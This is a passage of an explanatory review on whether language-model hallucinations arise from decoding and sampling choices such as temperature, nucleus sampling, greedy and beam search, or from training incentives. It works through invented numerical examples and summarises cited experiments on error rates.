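# Decoding, sampling and error snowballing as explanations of language-model fabrication

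## How a language model produces text, and what counts as fabrication

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, using probabilities learned from a large body of existing writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek run on these models. They sometimes make false statements in the same fluent, assured prose they use for true ones. Researchers usually call these false statements hallucinations, and they disagree about the cause. Some attribute them to the way a trained model generates text, and others to what training and grading reward.

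In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) report asking the model DeepSeek-V3 in May 2025 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three are wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn. At least two had to be wrong in any case, because the dates differ.

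A language model might give a wrong date for any of three reasons. It may never have learned the date, so any answer could only be a guess. It may have learned the date, but a random draw selected a different one. Or the error may have started with the first digit, because after a "0" or a "1" the natural continuation is the rest of a date, and it is too late to say "I don't know". Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how the model produces text.

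### From probabilities to text

Models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, rather than letters. A model may receive the word DEEPSEEK as the four tokens D, EEP, SEE and K. Kalai and colleagues say this makes counting letters harder. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds the word contains, it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials.

The model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the text so far. These probabilities add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution. They estimate how the text will continue and include no separate score for truth, although for well-documented facts the likely continuation is usually true.

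The probability of a whole text follows by multiplication. Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, set out the rule, which for a text y with tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on comes to

p(y) = p(y₁) × p(y₂ | y₁) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂) × …

The bar means "given". If the model is answering a question, the question stands to the right of the bar in every factor.

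The model supplies probability distributions, and a separate procedure, the decoding rule, turns them into text. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, appends the most probable token to the text, has the model compute the next distribution, and repeats until the end-of-text token is the most probable. Many other rules draw the next token at random according to its probability, often after sharpening or flattening the distribution (temperature) or cutting off its unlikely tail (nucleus sampling).

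Greedy decoding involves no randomness, but it does not always find the most probable text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has to name a city and gives "New" a probability of 0.6 and "Saint" 0.4. After "New", the probability is split among several cities, and the most probable continuation, "York", gets 0.5. After "Saint", "Petersburg" gets 0.9. By the product rule, "New York" has a probability of 0.30 and "Saint Petersburg" 0.36. Greedy decoding chooses "New" first, so it produces the less probable answer.

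The most probable text is not always a good one. Each extra token multiplies the text's overall probability by a number no greater than 1, which favours short texts, and Wiher and colleagues cite the finding that for machine-translation models the most probable output is often the empty string. "The model's most probable answer" can mean either the text that greedy decoding produces or the text with the highest overall probability, and neither is guaranteed to be true.

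Under any decoding rule, the chosen token joins the context, and every later distribution depends on it. Ordinary decoding has no step for deleting earlier tokens. A model can write "sorry, that was wrong", but only after the mistake, which stays in the context. It may also generate text that justifies the mistake, which researchers call snowballing.

### Base models, post-training and calibration

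Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its distributions, so that it gives high probability to the text in a very large corpus. This produces a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Given "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", a base model will continue with a date, because similar sentences do. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example dialogues and rewarding good responses.

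Post-training can teach a model to abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". But it has not made models abstain reliably. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek in November 2025 what PGGB stands for. Each model gave a different wrong expansion, one of which was "Perfect Guard Group Buy". None asked for more context, though a careful human assistant would have.

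Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model gives match how often it is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she forecast a 70 per cent chance. Base models tend to be well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. The base model's probabilities closely matched its success rate, but the match got worse after reinforcement learning, the reward-based part of post-training.

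A calibrated model can still fabricate. If a model has no information about somebody's birthday and assigns a probability of 1/365 to each date, it is perfectly calibrated. But if it has to name a date, it will be wrong 364 times out of 365, whether it samples at random or picks greedily. It could avoid these errors only by abstaining instead of naming a date.

### What counts as a fabrication

A fabrication is a plausible, specific and false statement that a model presents as fact. The more common word is "hallucination", which OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines in nearly the same way, as "plausible but false statements". The definition here excludes gibberish, which is not plausible, and an answer like "sometime in autumn" for Kalai's birthday, which is hardly specific (and is true). It also excludes false sentences in a short story that the user asked for and guesses that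 the model labels as guesses, because these are not presented as fact.

Some researchers use the word more narrowly. In *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, fabrication, or confabulation, means answers that a model gives without enough knowledge and that vary arbitrarily between attempts. The three birthdays fit this definition well. But a model can also give the same wrong answer every time, with high probability. The broader definition counts this as fabrication too, and it is harder to explain by random sampling.

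Experiments seldom measure exactly what the definition describes. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026), for example, treats "hallucinated" and "incorrect" as interchangeable. On short trivia questions, it counts a response as a hallucination if the response contains none of the accepted names for the right answer. This rule also counts "I don't know" and correct answers under unlisted names as hallucinations. It is a reasonable shortcut where models nearly always answer, but the figures primarily measure how often models answer wrongly and only approximate how often they fabricate.

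A statement that is false about the world is different from one that is unfaithful to a document the model was supposed to follow. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, call the first a matter of factuality and the second a matter of faithfulness. Their examples come from summarization. In one, the article gives 2019 as the year US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine, but the summary gives 2021. They call this an intrinsic hallucination because the output contradicts its source. In another, the summary adds that China has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article does not mention. They call this an extrinsic hallucination, and it may well be true.

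So a statement can be correct even if it is unfaithful to its source, and false because it faithfully repeats a source's mistake. Papers also define the labels differently. Kalai and colleagues define an extrinsic hallucination as one that contradicts the training data or external reality, which rules out harmless true additions. The main concern here is false statements about the world, and the typical experiment is "closed-book" question answering, in which the model gets a question and no document to consult.

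### Missing facts and misstated facts

A model that gives a false answer about the world may lack the fact, or it may have the fact, in the sense that it produces it reliably in other circumstances, and still state something else. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated these cases by asking a model each trivia question six times, once with greedy decoding and five times with moderate random sampling. They counted the model as lacking the fact if the right answer never appeared and as having it if the right answer appeared all six times. They set aside everything in between.

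Changing the prompt can make a model give a wrong answer to a question it had answered correctly. Llama-3.1-8B correctly gave the polar bear as the national animal of Greenland, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt included an instruction to be factual and precise. Across three models of seven to nine billion parameters and four kinds of altered prompt, the models gave wrong answers for between 4 and 24 per cent of the facts they had previously given correctly. Error rates were highest when the prompt already contained other wrong answers, but even the mildest changes of wording produced some errors.

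The two kinds of error respond differently to prompting. When Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to answer factually regardless of any issues in the text, it corrected between 9 and 51 per cent of the errors on facts the models had, but only about 1 to 3 per cent of the errors where the fact was missing. Part of this gap comes from how the questions were selected. Those in the first group were included because the models had answered them correctly under a plain prompt, so many changes of wording might have restored the right answer.

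As a second check that does not rely on wording, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) altered the models' internal activations while they answered. This removed up to 22 per cent of the errors on facts the models had learned and less than 8 per cent of the others. The distinction between the two kinds of error therefore seems real, though sorting questions by six answers will put some in the wrong group.

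A model may answer a question wrongly even when it can state each relevant fact separately. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes a test in which models answer questions about scientists by choosing between two candidates. For one Claude setting, about 61 per cent of the errors were on questions where the model had given both decisive facts correctly when asked for them separately. These errors are better described as failures to use known facts than as a lack of knowledge.

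### A test with fixed weights

A generation-time explanation attributes a fabrication to how the model generated the text. A direct test is to keep the model's weights fixed, change the decoding rule or the opening words, and see whether the falsehood disappears. If it does, the same trained model could have avoided it. If the falsehood survives every such change, the cause lies in the weights, and so in the training that set them.

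A fabrication can disappear only to be replaced by another. When asked again for Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 changed its answer from 03-07 to 15-06. A model that doesn't know the date will also sometimes give the right one by chance if it samples often enough. So the test is passed only if the fabrication is replaced by the truth more often than chance would predict, or by an abstention. The weights must also stay fixed. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spells out DEEPSEEK letter by letter before answering and correctly counts one D, where DeepSeek-V3 failed. But R1 was also trained differently, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the generation method from that of the training.

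*Revisiting Greedy Decoding for Visual Question Answering* (2026) compares several decoding rules on one small model, Qwen2.5-VL, which answers questions about images. Greedy decoding had the lowest hallucination rate, at 34 per cent. The choice of rule therefore made a difference, but sampling cannot explain the hallucinations that remained under greedy decoding, which involves no random choice.

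In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) instead gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let each model continue greedily. On answers of two or more tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model, whereas a random first token reduced accuracy. The correct first token is itself a clue, because a model that has to continue from "Saint" can no longer answer "Moscow". Sok and colleagues accept this, call the corrected errors "cue-recoverable", and leave it to further experiments to show that the model had the fact. Their result does show that, for many wrong answers, the model could complete the correct answer when given its first token.

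Four explanations attribute fabrication to the generation process. The first is random sampling, which can draw an unlikely, false token when the most likely one would have been right. The second is token selection, where the rule for choosing tokens picks a wrong one even though the model gave the right answer substantial probability, for instance because that probability was split between several ways of writing the answer. The third is exposure bias, a mismatch between training and use. In training, the model continues human text, but in use it continues its own, which may drift away from the kind of text it learned from. The fourth is early commitment, where one wrong token fixes the content of the answer and the text that follows completes or justifies it.

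The rival incentive explanation is that models fabricate because training and grading reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues, its best-known proponents, do not think that generating text token by token is the root cause, and they point out that people also speak one word at a time. On their account, the birthday answers had gone wrong before the first digit appeared, because the model was already disposed to give a date when it should have given none.

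## Random sampling as a cause: temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling

Random sampling is the simplest generation-time explanation of fabrication. Chatbots usually draw each token at random from the model's probability distribution, so a model that gives the right date a probability of 0.9 will still write a wrong one about one time in ten. If sampling is the cause, removing the randomness should prevent the fabrication. Whether it does depends partly on the sampling rule, but much more on which answer the model ranks first.

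### Three rules for drawing a token

A model starts by computing a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The score can be any number, positive or negative. To turn scores into probabilities, the software raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Temperature comes in just before this step, when the software divides every score by a number T. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give the formula, which in simpler notation is

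p(i) = exp(uᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / T)

where uᵢ is the score of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. At T = 1 the probabilities stay as the model computed them. A smaller T widens the gaps between the scores, so likely tokens become likelier still, and a larger T narrows the gaps.

The same adjustment can be made directly to the probabilities by raising each one to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. At T = 0.5 this means squaring, so two tokens' probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.64 and 0.04, which rescale to 0.94 and 0.06. At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software uses greedy decoding at that setting.

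Unlike temperature alone, top-k sampling rules some tokens out. It keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probability of the rest to zero, and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. No single k suits every position. After "The capital of France is", one token should have nearly all the probability, but a k of 40 keeps 39 others. At the start of a sentence, hundreds of tokens may be reasonable, and the same k excludes most of them. Holtzman and colleagues point out that rescaling makes the problem worse where k is too large, because it raises the probability of every unsuitable token that was kept.

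They proposed nucleus sampling as a remedy. It fixes a share of the probability, p, and lets the number of tokens vary:

V(p) = the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p

P′(x) = P(x) / p′ for a token x in V(p), and 0 for every other token

Here p′ is the total probability of the set, which is usually slightly more than p because the last token added tends to push the total past p. The set may contain a single token when one token has nearly all the probability, or a thousand when many continuations are plausible. Developers can also combine the rules, for example by lowering the temperature before removing the least likely tokens.

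### Why developers adopted sampling

Developers took up sampling because searching for the most probable text produced bad prose. The usual method, beam search, extends several partial texts by one token at a time and keeps a fixed number of the most probable results at each step. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, an opening about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search with 32 partial texts began a sensible sentence about a study in a scientific journal, then repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. With 64 or more, the output ended immediately.

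Part of the cause was a feedback loop in which each appearance of a phrase made it more likely to appear again. By contrast, when Holtzman and colleagues plotted the probability that GPT-2 assigned to each word of a human text, the line jumped up and down, because people keep choosing words that are not the most predictable.

Drawing from the full distribution had the opposite problem and produced strange text. From the same opening, the model wrote about "cattle called Bolivian Cavalleros" and quoted a Professor Chuperas Omwell. Holtzman and colleagues blamed the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but together get drawn too often. Once one is drawn, the model has to continue a strange text, and more strange tokens follow. Across 5,000 generated passages of up to 200 tokens, nucleus sampling came closest to the average predictability of human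 text.

Holtzman and colleagues compared the methods on fluency, variety and likeness to human writing, but did not test whether the output was true. Their task was one where thousands of continuations would have been acceptable. They noted that repetition is less of a problem in translation and summarization, where the input constrains the output. A question with one right answer constrains the output even more, so the case for randomness is weakest for such questions, where fabrication matters most.

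### What a random draw can explain

Suppose a model answers a question with a single token drawn from four candidates. The right answer has a probability of 0.60, and the three wrong ones have 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. At temperature 1 the model is wrong 40 per cent of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, giving 0.36, 0.04, 0.0225 and 0.0025, and then divides each by their sum, 0.425. The right answer now has a probability of about 0.85, and the error rate falls to about 15 per cent.

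Nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 hardly helps in this example. The top two candidates add up to only 0.80, so the rule also keeps the third, which brings the total to 0.95. It removes only the least likely wrong answer, which leaves an error rate of 1 − 0.60/0.95, or about 37 per cent, whereas greedy decoding always gives the right answer.

If we swap the first two numbers, so that the right answer has a probability of 0.20 and a wrong one has 0.60, the calculations stay the same but the results reverse.

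| Decoding rule | Errors if the right answer has 0.60 | Errors if the right answer has 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 80% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 15% | 91% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 25% | 75% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 37% | 79% |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% |

Lowering the temperature makes a model produce its most probable answer more often, whether or not that answer is true. Random sampling can therefore explain an error only if the false answer was not the most probable one. If it was, either the model lacked the correct fact or it had learned the fact but ranked it too low.

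Calibration gives an idea of how much sampling adds on average. Imagine a large set of questions on which a calibrated model shows these same four probabilities, so that its favourite is right 60 per cent of the time, its second candidate 20 per cent, and so on. Greedy decoding is then wrong on 40 per cent of the questions. For sampling at temperature 1, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of drawing each candidate times the chance that it is right:

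0.60² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.425

Sampling is therefore wrong on 57.5 per cent of the questions. Greedy decoding would still be wrong on 40 per cent, so sampling accounts for the other 17.5 points. The sum of the squared probabilities can never be larger than the largest probability, so a calibrated model never does worse on average by decoding greedily. The advantage disappears when the model is certain, because both rules then give the same answer, and when it gives all 365 birthdays the same probability, because both rules are then right only one time in 365.

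Real question sets contain both kinds of case from the table, and models are not perfectly calibrated on all of them. With the table's invented numbers, greedy decoding beats temperature 1 only if the right answer is the model's most probable one on more than a third of the questions. Near that threshold, the overall error rate would barely change with temperature, even though error rates on individual questions would change a lot, some rising and others falling.

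Some methods use randomness to reduce errors. Self-consistency decoding, for example, samples several worked solutions to a problem and takes the most common final answer. On the four-candidate question, a large enough vote would always pick the candidate with the highest probability, just as greedy decoding does, so it would eliminate the errors in the middle column of the table but produce those in the last column every time. Voting helps more on problems that need longer reasoning, because several routes can lead to the same right answer and the vote counts them together.

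### Randomness late in a sentence

*Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) measured how much sampling reduced accuracy in five models, from 126 million to 530 billion parameters. Each model was given a sentence to continue, and a program calculated the share of named entities in the continuation, such as people and places, that did not appear in the relevant Wikipedia article. The largest model's entity error rate was 33.3 per cent with nucleus sampling at p = 0.9 and 20.9 per cent with greedy decoding. The gap was about 12 to 15 percentage points for models of every size.

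The measure is rough, since a name can be missing from an article and still be correct. On 200 continuations, it correlated fairly well (−0.77) with the verdicts of one of the researchers, who checked the texts against Wikipedia, but less well (−0.46) with a majority vote that included two paid annotators. Greedy decoding also produced far more repetition, and a text that repeats one true statement has fewer chances to include a false one. Sampling may therefore reduce factual accuracy somewhat less than the figures suggest.

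The errors made under greedy decoding are as informative as the gap, because no random draw produced them. The 530-billion-parameter model attributed the novel behind the film *The Best of Me* to Gayle Forman instead of Nicholas Sparks, who writes similar books. It also wrote that Samuel Witwer's father was a Lutheran minister, which Lee and colleagues classed as made up.

Lee and colleagues suggested that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than early. After nothing at all, almost any word can begin a true sentence. After "Samuel Witwer's father is", very few can complete one. They offered this as a hypothesis and built a decoding rule on it, factual-nucleus sampling, in which the share p shrinks with each token:

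pₜ = max(ω, p × λᵗ⁻¹)

Here t is the token's position in the sentence, λ is the rate of decay and ω is a floor that stops the rule from becoming greedy. p returns to its starting value at every full stop. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, the share is 0.90 for the first token, 0.59 for the fifth and 0.35 for the tenth, and it reaches the floor at the twelfth.

On the model with 1.3 billion parameters, these settings cut the entity error rate from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, close to the 39.9 per cent of greedy decoding. The diversity score fell from 0.88 under ordinary nucleus sampling to 0.55, still far above the 0.05 of greedy decoding. A lower fixed p also reduces errors, but Lee and colleagues found that the shrinking p gave fewer errors at the same level of diversity.

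This result supports the hypothesis but does not quite establish it. A sharper test would reverse the schedule, with little randomness at the start of a sentence and a lot at the end, and see whether errors rise. Position may also be a proxy for the number of true continuations, which Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate for each token in *REAL Sampling*. They observed that a model can be uncertain because it lacks a fact, such as who wrote a film's screenplay, or because it is at the start of a sentence that could go in many directions. The probabilities can look much the same in both cases, but randomness is harmful only when the model lacks the fact.

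To tell the situations apart, Chang and colleagues compared models of different sizes from one family. If the larger models are more certain about the next token, the uncertainty probably reflects missing knowledge. If models of all sizes are equally uncertain, the text is probably open at that point. They trained a small model to predict how much uncertainty an infinitely large model would still have, and set

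p = exp(−d / T)

where d is the predicted excess uncertainty of the actual model and T is an adjustable constant, separate from the sampling temperature. With no excess, p is 1 and the whole distribution remains available. As the excess grows, p falls towards zero. On Pythia 6.9B, an open model, this rule gave text that was both more accurate and more varied than nucleus sampling did.

Chang and colleagues infer that decoding methods are "major sources of the hallucination" from earlier evidence that models' internal states often contain signs of their errors. Their experiment supports a weaker claim. Where the model lacks a fact, a low p makes it output its most probable guess, which is more often right than a randomly sampled one but can still be a fabrication. They beat greedy decoding on accuracy only after adding contrastive decoding, which changes the probabilities before sampling.

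Lee and colleagues' training experiment also limits what sampling can explain. They trained the 1.3-billion-parameter model further on Wikipedia, placing each article's title in front of its sentences and focusing the training on the second half of each sentence. They then sampled as before, with p = 0.9. The entity error rate fell from 52.4 to 31.6 per cent, a bigger improvement than the original model got from greedy decoding. This improvement came from better distributions, since the sampling was just as random. Ordinary further training on Wikipedia made no difference, so the method of training mattered more than the extra text.

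### Temperature experiments since 2025

Recent experiments have produced conflicting results on whether errors rise with temperature at all. If sampling were the main cause of fabrication, they should rise steeply.

The clearest rise comes from chemistry. Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Hallucinations Help?*, had Llama-3.1-8B describe molecules in ordinary English from strings of symbols encoding their structure. They varied the temperature between 0.1 and 0.9 and used a separate program to score how well each description agreed with a reference. Agreement fell as the temperature rose, but scores were low overall. At a temperature of 0.6, six of the seven models studied had average consistency scores between 7 and 14 per cent. The references were also written by another model, trained on molecules, so a low score may mean only that a description differed from the reference, not that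 it was false.

Indukuri and Agrawal (2026), in *Grounded Optimization*, found slightly fewer distortions at higher temperature. They asked GPT-4.1-nano to tailor 25 synthetic résumés to particular job advertisements and counted four kinds of distortion, such as listing software that did not yet exist when the applicant held the job. The model averaged 2.48 distortions per résumé at temperature 0 and 1.80 at temperature 1. The standard deviation was larger than the average at every temperature, and Indukuri and Agrawal warn against reading much into the trend.

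If the fall is real, the second column of errors in the worked example suggests a possible reason. Nearly all of the fall came from incidents in which the model added cloud-computing products that the original job did not mention. These incidents dropped from 55 to 36, while anachronisms rose from 7 to 8. The advertisements asked for such products by name, so adding them was probably the model's most likely output, and random sampling would sometimes have selected something else.

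With a full set of safeguards, including instructions not to invent anything, the trend reversed and incidents rose with temperature, from 0.12 per résumé to 0.24, or from three in total to six. The safeguards also removed any added cloud products before the count, so the comparison covers only other kinds of error. The rise still makes sense, because if the instructions make the truthful version the model's most likely output, more randomness can only lead away from it. At temperature 1, the model credited a bank analyst with using vector databases between 2017 and 2019, years before they were common, but it did not at temperature 0.

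Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, found almost no change in most models. They gave four models of about seven billion parameters medical questions together with a text containing the relevant information. They turned each answer and its reference answer into networks of simple statements and scored the two networks' similarity from 0 to 1. The table shows their scores for one of two question sets, along with the résumé results.

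| Study and model | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indukuri and Agrawal: incidents per résumé, GPT-4.1-nano | 2.48 | 2.12 | 1.72 | 1.80 |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Arumugam and colleagues: similarity to reference, Gemma-7B | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| The same, Llama-2-7B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| The same, Mistral-7B | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
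| The same, Falcon-7B | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.47 |

Falcon-7B is the exception, and its score also fell on the second question set, from 0.45 to 0.39. The three stable models had been through instruction tuning, a form of post-training, whereas Arumugam and colleagues describe Falcon-7B only as a baseline. Post-training may concentrate a model's probability on fewer tokens, which would reduce the effect of temperature, but the experiment was not designed to test this. Similarity is also a rough measure of truth, because an answer with one wrong number can closely resemble the reference.

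None of these experiments used closed-book factual questions with a single right answer, for which the sampling explanation's prediction is most definite. A better experiment would ask one model many such questions, sample many answers to each at several temperatures, and report results separately for the questions the model gets right and wrong under greedy decoding. If the worked example is a fair guide, errors should rise with temperature in the first group and fall in the second, and a single average would hide both changes.

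### Why answers can vary at temperature zero

Treating temperature 0 as free of randomness in an experiment is a small mistake, because users who send the same question twice at that setting sometimes get different answers. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026), which argues against forcing models to be fully repeatable, traces much of this variation to rounding.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 again leaves 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A language model performs many additions in parallel, and their order can change with how the server groups one user's request with those of others. The user can neither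 see nor control that grouping.

These rounding differences are tiny and normally have no effect, because greedy decoding depends only on which token ranks first. They matter when two tokens are almost tied. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, the next word in a recipe after "sugar, flour, and" could be "eggs", with a probability of 0.500, or "butter", with 0.499. A rounding difference can reverse that order, and everything after that word may then differ as well. Answers can also change because providers sometimes update a model without changing its name.

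Joshi and colleagues cite measurements in which accuracy on the same tasks varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0. Engineers can remove most of this variation by fixing the order of the additions, but this makes the model somewhat slower.

Rounding, however, gives the sampling explanation little support. It can decide between two nearly equal candidates, but it cannot overturn a lead of 0.60 to 0.20. Near-ties should be common where a model has no information, as with the 365 equally likely birthdays, so a fabricated date might well change between runs at temperature 0. If the computation were perfectly repeatable, the model would give the same wrong birthday every time.

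### Errors that change with the seed

Sampling software generates its random draws from a starting number, the seed. Some fabrications change when the seed changes, and others recur every time. Semantic entropy is a way to measure this difference without knowing the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues brought it to wide attention in *Nature* in 2024, and *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) describes and tests the method.

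The software asks the model the same question N times at a temperature above zero. It then sorts the answers into groups by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If group k contains a share pₖ of the answers, the semantic entropy is

SE = − Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

If all the answers mean the same, the result is 0. If ten answers split six to four between two meanings, it is 0.67 (using natural logarithms). DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai give log 3, or 1.10, the highest possible value for three answers. A high value suggests that the model's answer is more or less arbitrary.

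Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers are spread, regardless of which one is true. In the worked example, the four probabilities give an entropy of about 1.06 whether the right answer has a probability of 0.60 or 0.20. Lowering the temperature would help in the first case and hurt in the second, but semantic entropy does not distinguish the two.

An error can change with the random seed even if sampling didn't cause it. Sampling determined which wrong birthday DeepSeek-V3 gave, but it would have caused the error only if the right date had been the model's most likely answer. In that case, the right date should have turned up often.

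Sampling is an even less likely cause when the same wrong answer appears in every sample, and Pawar and colleagues found many such cases. Their tests covered seven datasets and four models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and most used ten samples per question at temperature 1. Depending on the dataset, all the samples fell into a single group for 39 to 99 per cent of the questions that led to hallucinations. The share was lowest for general-knowledge questions chosen for their ambiguity, where several answers can be correct, and highest for summaries of financial texts full of similar names and figures.

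These percentages probably overstate how often the model repeated the same mistake. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by how similar their numerical representations were, and two long summaries that differ in one figure can look nearly identical on that measure. The highest figure also measures faithfulness to a supplied text rather than recall of facts. Still, the lowest figure means that for about two in five of the ambiguous questions that produced hallucinations, ten random draws gave answers that the software put in the same group.

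More randomness had little effect on this. When Pawar and colleagues raised the temperature on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the share of all questions with a single group of answers fell from 89 to 79 per cent. Standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62 on the seven datasets as a detector of GPT-5.4's hallucinations, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

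Token probabilities sometimes showed uncertainty that was not visible in the finished answers. When all the samples agreed, wrong answers typically had more token-level uncertainty than right ones on six of the seven datasets. But between 21 and 56 per cent of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset, had less uncertainty than a typical correct answer. So repeated errors varied in how much competition they had from other tokens, and some had very little. These measurements don't show whether the competing tokens would have led to correct answers, and outsiders often lack the data to find out. For GPT-5.4, Pawar and colleagues could obtain only one candidate token at each position.

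## Wrong answers chosen when the right one is available

Greedy decoding sometimes writes a false answer even though the model gave the true one a substantial probability. Random sampling cannot explain these errors, but the rule for choosing tokens might. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it can miss an answer that is more probable as a whole. It also compares tokens rather than meanings, so it can pass over a right answer with several possible wordings for a wrong answer with only one.

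### Choosing a token and choosing an answer

In the earlier example with invented numbers, greedy decoding produced "New York" although "Saint Petersburg" was more probable as a whole. Beam search can avoid this mistake because it keeps several partial texts. With a beam width of 2, it keeps both "New" and "Saint" after the first step. It then calculates the probability of every one-token extension of both and keeps the two most probable, "Saint Petersburg" and "New York". Once the texts are complete, it outputs the more probable one.

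The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) treats greedy decoding as beam search with a width of 1. A wider beam is safer but can still lose the right answer. If two other tokens had been more probable than "Saint" at the first step, a beam of width 2 would have dropped "Saint", and no later step could have brought it back. Another textbook, *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), describes widths of 2 to 5 as usually sufficient.

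Every extra token lowers a text's probability, so developers often adjust for length before comparing the finished texts:

score = log p(y) / L^α

Here L is the number of tokens, and α is usually 0.75. A two-token answer with a log-probability of −2 scores −1.19, and a four-token answer with a log-probability of −3 scores −1.06, so the longer answer is chosen although it is less probable.

Without such a correction, a wide search can return an empty output. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) found that LLaMA-7B gave an empty output an average probability of about 1 in 9,000. A 100-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.9 is less likely, at about 1 in 38,000.

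This problem affects short factual answers less, because a model often concentrates its probability on a few of them. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) ran beam search with a width of 10 on trivia questions. When the answer had at most three tokens, the ten candidates together held at least 84 per cent of the probability for 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Searching for the most probable whole answer is therefore often feasible, but it helps only if that answer is true more often than the one greedy decoding produces.

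In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models of seven to nine billion parameters roughly 1,700 closed-book questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question at temperature 1. Greedy decoding was right on 21.2 per cent of the questions on average. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest overall probability raised this to 22.3 per cent, which on balance corrects about one in seventy of the greedy errors. Looking only one token ahead therefore caused some of the errors in this test, but very few.

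In the same experiment, one answer sampled at random was right only 13.3 per cent of the time on questions with a single right answer, about eight percentage points below greedy decoding.

### One answer in several wordings

Choosing the most probable whole answer can still produce a wrong one if the right answer has several names. Suppose a model gives "New York City" a probability of 0.25, "NYC" another 0.25 and "Boston" 0.30. "Boston" is the most probable text, although the two names for New York total 0.50. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem in multiple-choice tests, where only one wording of each answer is listed and the unlisted wordings take probability away from it.

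*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that splitting probability among different wordings of an answer cannot change which multiple-choice option ranks first if the total probability of all unlisted texts is smaller than the gap between the top two options. For example, if the listed options "New York City" and "Boston" differ by 0.05 and the unlisted "NYC" has a probability of 0.25, the split can decide the result.

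*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that picking the most probable text makes sense only if every other text is equally wrong. By that standard, "NYC" is as bad a substitute for "New York City" as "Boston" is. Minimum Bayes risk decoding instead chooses the answer that agrees best, on average, with the other answers the model is likely to give.

### Adding up the right first tokens

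Yeom and colleagues looked for this kind of split in real errors. In May 2026 they reported results for 18 Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, half of them base models and half their instruction-tuned versions. Each model answered 3,000 short trivia and search-engine questions with greedy decoding.

For every question, they collected the accepted names of the right answer, typically 5 to 20, and noted the first token of each name, with and without capitals and a leading space. This usually gave 12 to 20 tokens with which a right answer could begin. They then added up the probabilities of these tokens:

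P_mass = Σ P(v | question), summed over every token v that can begin a right answer

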